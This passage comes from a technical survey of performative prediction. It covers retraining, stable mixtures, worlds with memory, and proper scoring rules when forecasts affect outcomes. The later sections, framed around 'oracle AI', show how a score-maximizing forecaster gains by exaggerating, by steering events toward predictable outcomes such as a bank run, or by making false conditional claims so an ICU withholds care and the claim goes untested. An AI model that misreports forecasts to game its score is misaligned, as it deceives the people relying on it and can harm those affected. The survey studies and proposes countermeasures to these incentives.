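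g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

with a small λ. This g has the same fixed points as T. But because it mostly copies θ, its sensitivity is barely above 1, so the problem is hard even when influence only just exceeds the limit for retraining. The disguise has a price in precision. Where g moves a point by a small distance, T moves it 1/λ times as far, so a rough solution for g may be no solution for T. Hardness therefore begins very close to 1 if the forecaster wants a very precise answer, and further above 1 for a rough one. Just above 1, a fast algorithm can still find a roughly stable model.

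The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response. The paper also proves that any method that learns about the response only through retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This second result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

Both are worst-case results about models with many parameters, and particular problems can be much easier. If a forecaster reports a single probability and the response is continuous, bisection finds a stable prediction. The forecaster reports 0.5, checks whether the event happens more or less often than that, and repeats the process in the upper half of the range if more often or the lower half if less.

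*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining, with suitable scaling or a suitable penalty, can also converge under strong influence if even a small part of the signal in the data doesn't respond to the model. For some problems with a linear response, two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback and the stable point. In the charity appeal, the first two updates raise the report by 0.2 and then by 0.04, so each step is a fifth of the one before. The report is 0.7 after the first update, and adding all the remaining steps gives 0.7 + 0.04/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The same calculation finds the stable prediction of −2 in the example where retraining moved away from it.

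### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by allowing a mixture of models instead of requiring a single one. A mixture is a list of models from which one is drawn at random for each prediction. It is stable if, on the data its models produce, its average loss is no higher than that of any single rival model. In practice the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that its average loss is at most slightly higher than the best rival's.

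Their method comes from online learning, where a learner chooses a model each round and then sees an example. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same examples. With a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several common methods have this property when the loss is convex, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes. Refitting to all the data so far has it when the loss is strongly convex.

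Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret algorithm deploys models θ_1 to θ_T, an equal mixture of them is approximately stable. To see why, choose any rival θ' and compare its average loss with the mixture's:

(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ')], with z ~ D(θ_t)

Each term is an expected difference in loss on the data from θ_t. The algorithm receives only one example z_t from those data, so the proof splits the sum into two parts. The first is the difference in loss on the examples received, which is at most the regret divided by T. The second is the gap between the expected difference and the difference on those examples. This gap averages out to zero because each example is drawn fresh from D(θ_t) after the algorithm chooses θ_t. Winnings in a fair game average out to zero for the same reason, even if the player changes the bets along the way.

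The proof allows any response to the forecast, including a very strong or discontinuous one. A no-regret guarantee holds against an opponent who sees the learner's model before choosing the example, and people responding to a forecast can't do anything worse than that opponent. A version of the result also allows the response to depend on earlier models. The result doesn't contradict the PPAD result, which concerns single models.

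The threshold example is a good test of retraining because no single report is stable. The table compares refitting to the latest outcome with refitting to all outcomes so far, starting from a report of 0.5.

| Round | Report, latest outcome only | Report, all outcomes so far | Outcome in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
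| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Both forecasters face the same outcomes, but the first is as wrong as possible in every round after round one. Over 100 rounds its average loss is 0.99, whereas a constant report of 0.5 would have lost 0.25 on the same outcomes. The second forecaster's reports move closer to 0.5, and its average loss is 0.268. That is 0.018 more than the constant report's loss, well within the general bound for refitting to all data, which is (1 + ln T)/T for a squared score on one probability, or 0.056 after 100 rounds. As the rounds continue, the mixture's performative risk also approaches the lowest possible value, 0.25.

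The individual forecasts are still poor, however, because the event never happens after a report of 0.5 and always happens after a report of 0.49. The mixture is stable because these errors balance across rounds, but they don't balance for someone who reads only one forecast. A stable mixture therefore lacks the main advantage of a single stable report, which is that readers can take it at face value.

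### Fewer deployments, and a return to single models

The no-regret method can need many deployments. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore gives an algorithm designed to use few deployments. For a model with d parameters and a target gap of α, it needs roughly d log(1/α) deployments, whereas earlier methods needed a number that grew like a power of 1/α. When α is small, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

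Each deployment gives an average gradient, which the algorithm uses to cut away part of the remaining search region. Once the region is small enough, the algorithm stops deploying and calculates how much weight to give each model it has tried.

The paper also gives a short proof that approximately stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses a mixture and an opponent chooses the rival model. If the opponent chooses first, the mixture player can copy the rival, which leaves no gap. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the mixture player can do essentially as well when choosing first. Some mixture therefore leaves almost no gap against any rival, which makes it approximately stable.

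Convexity is essential here. Take the concave loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lower the farther the model is from the data, and suppose that the data always match the model, so z = θ. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data. If θ must lie between 0 and 1, then for any mixture of models, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 has a loss at least 0.25 lower than the mixture's on the mixture's data, so no mixture is close to stable.

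When influence is weak, the randomness is unnecessary. If εβ/γ is at most 1 and the 2020 assumptions hold, the average of the models in the mixture is approximately stable. The mixture must also meet a slightly stronger condition, which the algorithm can guarantee. This result covers the case where εβ/γ is exactly 1 and plain retraining can cycle. Averaging fails in the threshold example, which doesn't meet these conditions. The models there average to a report just below one half, and the event then always happens.

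### The rival's missing influence

Mixed stability has the same limitation as ordinary stability, because each rival is scored on data that the mixture produced rather than on data that the rival would produce itself. With the second charity, a forecaster who refits to all the data so far also ends up near 0.5, where the loss is 0.25. A report of 1 would have lost 0.5 on those records, so the algorithm has no regret relative to that report. But a forecaster who reported 1 every time would lose only 0.2.

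## What changes when the world remembers earlier predictions?

The original framework assumes that people respond to each new model as if it were the first. Borrowers don't behave like that. A credit history takes months to build, so last year's lending rules still affect who looks creditworthy today. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the old distribution as well as the model:

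d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

Here d_{t−1} is the distribution from the previous round, θ_t is the model deployed in round t, and d_t is the distribution that determines the model's loss. We call d_{t−1} the state, and a setting with a state is stateful. If the transition map does not depend on the state, it reduces to the distribution map D(θ).

Suppose the charity runs an appeal every month, and half of each month's chance of success carries over from the month before:

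q_t = 0.5q_{t−1} + 0.3 + 0.1p_t

Within a month, a forecast now has half its former influence, but repeating it builds up the effect. If the success rate starts at 0.5, repeated forecasts of 1 raise it to 0.65, 0.725 and then 0.7625, approaching 0.8. For any constant report p, the rate settles at 0.6 + 0.2p, as in the old formula.

### Worlds that settle

A fixed-point distribution for a model θ stays the same while θ is in use, so Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. The data don't always reach a fixed-point distribution. For example, if the success rate followed q_t = 1 − q_{t−1} regardless of the forecast, it could alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

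Brown and colleagues rule this out by limiting the transition map's joint sensitivity. A map is ε-jointly sensitive if, for any two states d and d' and any two models θ and θ',

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d'; θ')) ≤ εW(d, d') + ε‖θ − θ'‖

where W is the earth mover's distance. If ε is below 1, deploying the same model again and again is a contraction on the state. Each model then has exactly one fixed-point distribution, and the data approach it from any starting state.

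Stability now involves both the model and the data. A pair (d_S, θ_S) is stable when d_S is a fixed-point distribution for θ_S and θ_S has the lowest loss on d_S. The first condition means that people have finished adapting to the model, and the second means that retraining on d_S would return the same model. The charity's stable pair is a success rate of 0.75 and a report of 0.75.

### Optimal over what period?

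When the world remembers earlier predictions, a model's loss depends on when someone measures it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that even a developer who could calculate the best model for a settled population would still deploy the wrong model while the population was adjusting. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a model's long-run loss as its expected loss on its own fixed-point distribution. The long-run optimum is the model with the lowest long-run loss. This definition ignores the starting state and any loss incurred before the population reaches the fixed point.

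For the charity, the long-run optimum is still 0.833, because the settled success rate follows the old formula. Suppose the forecaster has been reporting 0.75 and switches to 0.833. The loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.1889 in the first month, because the report is now exaggerated and donors have barely responded. It then falls to 0.1861 in the second month and 0.1847 in the third, approaching 0.1833. After two months, the total loss is the same as if the forecaster had kept reporting 0.75, and from the third month on it is lower. A forecaster who cared only about a single month would do best by reporting 0.781.

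If a forecaster chose the best report for each month separately, its reports would gradually rise to 0.786 and stay there. Two competing forecasters who each reach half of the donors also report 0.786, because each counts only half of the total influence. The forecaster in the monthly appeal also counts only half, because the other half takes effect after the month is scored.

When the number of rounds is fixed, the best report may change from one round to the next. If the forecaster has long been reporting 0.833 and knows that next month's appeal is the last, the best final report is 0.792, because its influence on later months won't affect any score. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, mention the total loss over the whole period as an alternative goal, but like Brown and colleagues they use the long-run loss of a constant model.

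### Three kinds of memory

Brown and colleagues give three examples of transition maps. In the first, the population consists of k equal groups that respond to each new model in the same way but hear about it at different times. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on.

The second is geometric decay, in which a fixed share of the old distribution survives each round and the response to the new model replaces the rest:

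Tr(d; θ) = λd + (1 − λ)D(θ)

The monthly appeal works this way, with λ = 0.5. One interpretation is that a share 1 − λ of people learn of the current model each round. The influence of any past model is multiplied by λ each round, so it shrinks but never reaches zero.

In the third example, people move between categories at random, with probabilities that depend on the model. Suppose that under some lending model, 20% of applicants with short credit histories acquire long ones each round, and 10% of those with long histories lose them. Two thirds of applicants will eventually have long histories. Another model would have different rates and a different long-run share. Each model has a matrix of transition probabilities, which multiplies the old distribution to give the new one.

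### Memory can slow retraining or break it

If the charity's success rate starts at 0.5 and the forecaster reports the latest rate each month, the reports are 0.5, 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696. Without memory they were 0.5, 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748. Each round now removes two fifths of the distance from 0.75, so getting within 0.001 takes eleven rounds instead of four. Repeated gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 produces the same sequence in the appeal without memory, but there the slower convergence comes from the forecaster moving halfway to the latest success rate, rather than from donors moving halfway to their full response.

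Memory can also stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues show this with a squared loss and an outcome that always equals

d_t = 1 + εd_{t−1} + εθ_t

with predictions and outcomes restricted to values of at least 1. Retraining sets θ_t to the last outcome, so each prediction is 1 + 2ε times the one before. If ε is 0.6, the predictions go 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.368, and keep growing. Without the memory term the outcome is 1 + εθ, and the predictions go 1, 1.6, 1.96 and 2.176, approaching 2.5. The version without memory converges whenever ε is below 1, but the version with memory fails for any ε from one half up to 1.

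The long-run response differs. When ε is 0.6 and the model stays fixed, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so raising the prediction by 1 eventually raises the outcome by 1.5. The total influence is larger than it looks in any single round because each new response adds to the old one, instead of replacing part of it as in the charity appeal. Brown and colleagues prove that fixed-point distributions can differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) per unit change in the model, and the counterexample reaches that limit.

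Their main theorem keeps the 2020 assumptions about the loss, with smoothness β and strong convexity γ. Retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

For a squared loss, β = γ, so ε must be below one half, and the counterexample shows that this limit can't be raised. The condition is a rearrangement of the 2020 condition, εβ/γ < 1, with ε replaced by the long-run sensitivity ε/(1 − ε). The same substitution turns the earlier limit on the distance between stable and optimal models into 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)).

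The theorem is stricter than it needs to be for some kinds of memory, because joint sensitivity uses one number for two effects. In the charity appeal, the old success rate has an effect of 0.5 and the report an effect of 0.1. The single ε must cover the larger effect, 0.5, so the theorem narrowly fails to apply even though retraining converges. With separate limits, a for the state and b for the model, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable distribution by at most a + bβ/γ. For the charity, this bound is 0.6, the rate seen above. Under geometric decay, the bound is λ + (1 − λ)εβ/γ, where ε is now the sensitivity of D(θ). This bound is below 1 whenever the 2020 condition holds.

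Geometric decay can even help when the response overshoots. In the self-defeating example, where a report of p makes the event happen with probability 1 − p, retraining without memory alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If half of the old probability carries over each round, retraining from 0.3 reaches the stable report of 0.5 in one step. Averaging old and new data had a similar effect, but here the averaging happens in the population rather than in the training data.

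It's hard to know whether any of these conditions holds in practice. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify that a real population follows a fixed transition map, let alone to check its sensitivity. They present their guarantees as conditional, meaning that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world is not too sensitive to its history or to the model.

### Retraining every round, or waiting

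One way to deal with memory is delayed retraining, which keeps each model in use until the data have nearly settled and then fits a new one. Each new model is therefore trained on data that mostly reflect its predecessor's full effect, as in the theory without memory.

Waiting between refits reduces the number of refits but takes longer overall. Suppose the charity's forecaster keeps each report in place for five months, by which point only 3% of the old state is left. Getting from 0.5 to within 0.001 of 0.75 then takes four refits instead of eleven, but 20 months instead of 11. Brown and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. To get within δ of a stable model, plain retraining needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ), while their bound for delayed retraining is proportional to log²(1/δ). The theorem for delayed retraining also requires weaker influence, with ε below one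 third for a squared loss, partly because its proof allows for data that haven't fully settled.

When groups respond at different speeds, the main theorem doesn't apply, because old responses pass from group to group without shrinking. Brown and colleagues prove separately that both methods converge under the original condition, εβ/γ < 1. In this setting, the delayed version waits k rounds, until the slowest group has caught up.

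Brown and colleagues tested the two methods on a simulated bank, using the credit records from the 2020 simulation. They made three copies of the records, one for each group. The first group adjusted its features to the current model, the second to the previous model and the third to the one before that. They ran each method for 300 rounds at response strengths of 1, 25 and 75.

At the two lower strengths, delayed retraining needed fewer refits to converge, but plain retraining took fewer rounds at every strength. At the lower strengths, both methods became accurate long before their parameters settled, which suggests that a bank interested only in accuracy could stop retraining early. At the highest strength, delayed retraining became accurate much more slowly.

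In the simulation, at a strength of 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under plain retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining. The gap then closed as the model settled. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer because it lets the slower groups catch up, but they found no clear advantage. Ten further runs with different starting data for each group gave similar results, except that plain retraining converged more slowly from some starting points at the highest strength. In all of these runs, changing features was equally hard and expensive for every group, so we can't tell from them what happens when slower groups also find it harder or more expensive to adapt.

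### Learning from one person at a time

These theorems assume the developer sees the whole distribution after each round. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study a learner that sees a single example, takes one gradient step and deploys the new model immediately. The examples follow a controlled Markov chain, a random sequence in which each example depends on the previous one and on the model in use. For instance, an applicant who has begun to build a credit history might keep building on it when the bank changes its model.

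Memory biases each gradient. The example comes from a population still adjusting to the model, so the average gradient differs from the one that settled data would give. Li and Wai prove that the learner still reaches the stable model if its steps are small enough, because the population then stays nearly settled. With suitably shrinking steps, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, the same rate as for independent examples from a settled population. They need the same limit on influence as the 2020 result, εβ/γ < 1, because their ε measures how much the settled distribution changes.

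In a simulation with credit data, convergence was slightly slower when applicants adapted more slowly. In a simpler test of estimating an average, stronger memory reduced the error. Each new observation blended the previous one with a fresh one, which smoothed out some of the noise.

### Reaching the long-run optimum

Retraining is meant to find a stable model rather than the long-run optimum, and memory makes that optimum even harder to find. The data collected after a model is deployed still partly reflect earlier models, so one deployment is no longer enough to measure the model's long-run loss.

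One solution is to keep each model in place long enough for the old state to fade. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) hold a decision for an epoch of n rounds, so that only λⁿ of the old state remains, and then take a gradient step that accounts for the decision's effect on the data. If the developer knows the form of the response, the number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared distance from the optimum below a target a is roughly proportional to 1/a. If the developer can only observe losses, the number is roughly proportional to d²/a² for d parameters, because the developer then has to make a random change at each step and observe how the loss responds. Both rates match those for problems without memory, apart from logarithmic factors. The proofs require the long-run loss to be strongly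 convex, which excludes cases like the second charity, where the risk curves downward.

Ray and colleagues tried this on data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot project that adjusted street parking prices to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block of Beach Street, they estimated that raising the price by a dollar an hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points, and that 95.9% of the old state carries over each week. SFpark changed its prices about every eight weeks, by which time 72% of the old state would remain.

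In the simulation, however, holding each price for eight weeks was enough to get close to the optimum. The loss was almost entirely the squared gap between occupancy and a 70% target, so even a partial response showed whether to raise or lower the price. The simulated prices on Beach Street were lower than SFpark's and brought occupancy closer to the target. The charity's forecaster, by contrast, has to weigh influence against accuracy, and would settle on the wrong report if part of the influence were missing.

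These results depend on Ray and colleagues' estimate of how occupancy responds to price, which they made by fitting a line to data from the beginning and end of the pilot. Anything else that changed in between could distort the estimate. On one block of Hawthorne Street, the fitted line implied that higher prices attract more cars, and neither SFpark nor the new methods did well there.

Izzo and colleagues avoid waiting by calculating where the data will settle. Their method estimates two effects from recent deployments: the model's effect on the next state, B, and the old state's effect on the next state, M. The model's long-run effect is then

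(I − M)⁻¹B

where I is the identity matrix. For the charity this is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, the correct long-run influence, even if the success rate never settles during the experiment.

The two effects have to be separable, though. A charity forecaster who always reports the last success rate can't separate them, because the report always equals the old state. The forecaster can learn from the records only that their combined effect is 0.6. Izzo and colleagues therefore add small random changes to each deployed model.

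In one simulation, the method came close to the optimum within 50 deployments, even though a model had to be deployed 64 times to remove 99% of the old state's effect. In a simulated contest with spammers, it found the optimum in six deployments, while repeated gradient descent converged to a stable model with about 10% higher loss. The method requires the developer to know which family of distributions the data come from. Its general guarantee is also weak: the squared gradient of the long-run loss shrinks only at a rate of T^(−1/5) over T deployments, down to a floor set by errors in estimating the state.

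### Longer histories, outside changes and hidden states

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumption that the state is known and changes only in response to the model. Farina and Perdomo let the data in each round depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. They define stability for a whole sequence of models, because the data may never settle. A sequence is performatively stable if its average loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same data by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. Their no-regret result still holds if the loss is bounded.

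This removes every condition on the response, but it guarantees less than a stable pair does. The models may keep changing forever. Each rival is also scored on data it didn't produce, and when the world remembers earlier predictions, that data leaves out more of the rival's effects than it would without memory. A constant report of 0.833 scores worse than 0.75 on the records of a forecaster who has always reported 0.75, because those records contain none of the extra donations that months of higher forecasts would have brought in.

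In Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, part of the data changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as seasons or new laws:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t

P_t is the outside distribution and α_t is its share. The outside part does not depend on earlier models, so it weakens the feedback instead of prolonging it as geometric decay does, even though the formulas look similar. If α_t is always at least α, retraining converges if (1 − α)εβ/γ is below 1. If half of the charity's appeals ignored the forecast, each refit would remove nine tenths of the distance to the stable report instead of four fifths.

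The stable model now moves from round to round, so Lee and Zrnic compare the learner with each round's stable model and add up the extra loss. For retraining, the total is at most proportional to the learner's starting distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when outside changes are slow but may do badly when they are fast. Lee and Zrnic prove a similar but weaker result for the moving optimum, using a method that tries small random changes to the model. This result requires the performative risk to be convex in every round, which is more likely when the outside share is large.

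Chen and Hanasusanto, in *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States*, consider a decision maker who can't observe the state directly. A few numbers, such as average demand or the prevalence of a disease, summarize the population, and the decision maker has to estimate them from a limited sample each round. The decision maker also doesn't know the effects of the decisions. Chen and Hanasusanto measure success by comparing the total reward over a fixed number of rounds with what the best plan would earn for someone who knew everything from the start.

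With only one population and no way to reset it, an experiment can do lasting damage. The positive results therefore assume recoverability. Roughly, this means that from any two nearby states there are decisions that give similar rewards and bring the states closer together, so a small mistake loses only a limited amount of reward. Under this assumption, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero if the samples are large enough.

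They prove that without some such condition, for any method, the total shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose a charity's first bold forecast will either win loyal donors or drive them away for good, and the charity can't tell which from its existing records. It can find out only by making the forecast, which risks a permanent loss. If it avoids the forecast, it may miss a permanent gain.

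## What does a proper scoring rule reward when the forecast moves the event?

Suppose a model reports a single probability p, and the event then happens with probability f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues call the report honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, so that the forecaster still believes the report after making it. They are interested in oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Such a system looks safer if its score rewards honesty.

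A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast can't affect the event, only the honest report gets the best expected score. Under any such rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, as in the charity appeal. A forecaster who aims for stability is therefore honest, but one who aims for the best possible score usually isn't.

### The forecaster's stake in the event

Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that every proper score has the same form:

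S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q, with higher scores better. G is a convex function with slope g. Reporting p selects the line tangent to G at p, and the expected score is that line's height at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, so the tangent at q is the highest of them there, and reporting p = q maximizes the expected score. For the squared score, defined as minus the squared loss, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1.

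The slope g(p) is also the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. After a report of 0.75, the charity's forecaster loses 0.0625 if the appeal succeeds and 0.5625 if it fails. The forecaster therefore has a stake of 0.5 in its success, much like someone who has bet on it. The stake is harmless if the forecaster can't affect the event. Otherwise, raising the report changes the expected score at the rate

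g'(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f'(p)

where g' is the curvature of G and f' is the forecast's influence. The first term pulls the report towards the event's probability. The second is the stake multiplied by the influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. For the charity it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so exaggerating pays.

A fixed point between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only if the influence or the stake is zero there. A strictly proper score can make the stake zero for at most one report, because a strictly convex curve is flat at one point at most. For the squared score, that report is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, an optimal report between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. The result depends on f being random in this way. Real donors might ignore small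 changes in a forecast, which would make the response flat in places and leave some honest reports optimal.

The report with the lowest average loss can differ greatly from the only honest report. Suppose that a report of p gives the event probability q = 0.06 + 0.9p. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the average loss is 0.24. A report of 1 makes the event happen 96% of the time, so its average loss is 0.04. That report is 4 percentage points from the probability it produces but 40 points from the fixed point. Every strictly proper score has examples like this, and as the influence approaches 1, the best report's distance from the fixed point can approach its maximum.

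### How large the error can be

At an optimal report between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel, which gives the forecaster's error:

p − f(p) = f'(p)g(p)/g'(p)

The error is the influence times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes, in which this quantity is an upper limit on the error. If the influence never exceeds L, and L is below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most this limit divided by 1 − L.

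For the squared score, g(p)/g'(p) is p − 0.5, so the error is at most half the influence. The charity forecaster's best report, 0.833, has an error of 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067. The error can reach the limit. If q = 0.625 + 0.25p, the best report is 1, but the event then happens 87.5% of the time, so the error is 0.125, half the influence of 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. Under this score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the influence. The charity's forecaster would report 0.806, and the appeal would then succeed with probability 0.761.

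*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rules as training rewards for language models and notes that they all have the same optimal report. That holds for events the forecasts can't affect. In the charity appeal, where the forecast affects the outcome, each rule has a different optimal report.

### A rule that makes the error small

The error is small when the score's curvature is always large compared with its slope, according to the error formula. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential score, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is Ke^(Kp), so the error is at most the influence divided by K. A large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

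| Score | Best report for the charity | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.067 |
| Logarithmic | 0.806 | 0.761 | 0.045 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.010 |

The drawback is that the penalties for inaccuracy become extremely uneven. With K = 20, the penalty for a mistake of a given size is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Cutting the charity forecaster's error to 0.001 would require K = 200, which would make that ratio a 44-digit number. An AI model trained with such a score might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. A human expert would have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another.

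No other scoring rule avoids this. The slope can stay small relative to the curvature only if it grows by a large percentage with each small step in the forecast, like compound interest at a high rate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule guaranteeing a small error must have penalties whose ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between one quarter and three quarters.

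No proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport only up or down the slope of G, and strong curvature penalizes those errors heavily. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each outcome, and G is a surface above that triangle. The forecaster can then also misreport along a contour line, where G stays constant.

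The proof uses the fact that every such surface has a short stretch of contour that is almost straight. It then constructs a response in which a sideways misreport pushes the true probabilities uphill, where scores are higher. This raises the score by more than the error lowers it, so a dishonest report scores higher than every nearly honest one. The error this forces is small, only about 1.3% of the influence when the influence is weak. But a designer who knows only the strength of the influence can't choose a rule that guarantees a smaller error.

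### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best reports under the squared score when there are five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they chose a random distribution to follow a forecast that gave that outcome probability 1, and they blended these distributions for forecasts in between. The calculation finished within the two-minute limit for 948 of 1,000 responses generated this way.

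The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, was 0.100, and the quartiles were 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. An error of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The best reports were on average 0.152 from the fixed point.

Errors of this size would matter to anyone relying on the forecasts, but the simulated forecaster was unusually powerful. Every outcome's probability depended entirely on the forecast, and the average influence was about 0.56, nearly three times the charity forecaster's. Errors also tended to be larger when the fixed point was farther from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and they correlated more strongly with this distance (0.41) than with influence (0.31).

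### Choosing between honest forecasts

Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports can have a reason to influence events. In the bank-run example, the newspaper has three honest forecasts to choose from: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. After a forecast of p, a run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Report | Probability of a run | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
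| 0.1 (honest) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The squared score rewards forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 more than 0.6 because they make the event more predictable. It rewards the two equally, although the bank probably survives at 0.1 and probably fails at 0.9. If the forecaster is also allowed to be dishonest, the best-scoring report is that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

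Other proper scores have the same problem. Since G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest. A score that treats the two outcomes alike rewards whichever is farther from one half. The exponential score always rewards the highest most, which here means a probable bank run. A mirror-image version would reward the lowest most, so a designer who knows which outcome is better can choose the version that favours it. With many questions, though, the designer would have to decide which outcome is better for each one.

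Retraining avoids the preference because it never compares fixed points. If the newspaper refits its forecast to the latest frequency of runs, any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any above it leads to 0.9. The resulting forecast is honest, but whether the bank survives depends on where the forecaster started.

### Audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers punishing dishonest forecasters through audits, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the probability the event had before the forecast. Adding audits to a strictly proper score reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Near the honest report, a small exaggeration barely changes the expected penalty, while the gain from influence is proportional to the exaggeration.

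The charity appeal fits one of Chan's models, with 0.75 as the original probability. If the expected audit penalty equals the squared distance between the report and 0.75, the best report falls from 0.833 to 0.781. If the penalty is ten times as large, the best report is 0.755.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then has no stake in the event, and the honest report minimizes the expected audit cost. But an auditor has to know roughly what the true probability was, in which case the forecast may not be needed. Chan also acknowledges that it's unclear how to impose audit costs on an algorithm.

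The original probability also isn't always a fixed point. In Chan's second model, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when a candidate seems certain to win and supporters stay home. If the original probability is 0.9, the audit rewards a report of 0.9, but the event then happens only 64% of the time.

### Scoring several outcomes together

Another approach is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the forecaster's error from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If n appeals all receive the forecast p, and a share r of them succeed, the estimate is

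(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (f(p) − p)², the expected squared error minus the outcome's variance. The charity's forecaster would then lose 0.0044 on average by reporting 0.833 and nothing by reporting 0.75. All three honest forecasts in the bank-run example would also have an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer one over another.

The method needs at least two outcomes, because the expected score from one outcome is linear in the event's probability and the squared error is not. It therefore can't score a forecast of a single election or bank run. With only a few outcomes the estimate may be noisy, but the noise doesn't change which report is best on average. The method also can't produce an honest forecast where no fixed point exists.

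### Questions the forecast can't affect

A forecaster has no reason to misreport if the forecast doesn't affect the answer to the question. One way to arrange this is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons so that new public health measures would have little effect on the results.

Another proposal, by Armstrong and O'Rorke, is to ask an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. The developer sometimes hides the answer and scores the AI only on the hidden answers. The AI can't gain by influencing readers because a scored answer has no readers. But the answer describes a world without the forecast, so it may be wrong once people read it. If the charity appeal has a 70% chance of success with no forecast, an honest answer is 0.7, but publishing it raises the chance to 0.74.

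A conditional forecast can remain correct after publication. In the stylised epidemic, policymakers respond to any forecast of infections in a way that makes it wrong. A forecaster can still correctly say that infections will be high without social distancing and low with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, and it stays correct when published.

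When forecasts are conditional on a decision, the forecaster can influence which condition occurs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Suppose that doctors give extra care if the forecaster says it lowers the risk. An honest forecaster reports 20% with care and 90% without, so the doctors provide the care, and the forecaster's average squared loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the doctors withhold it. The false claim about care is then never tested, and the accurate forecast of 90% without care has an average loss of only 0.09.

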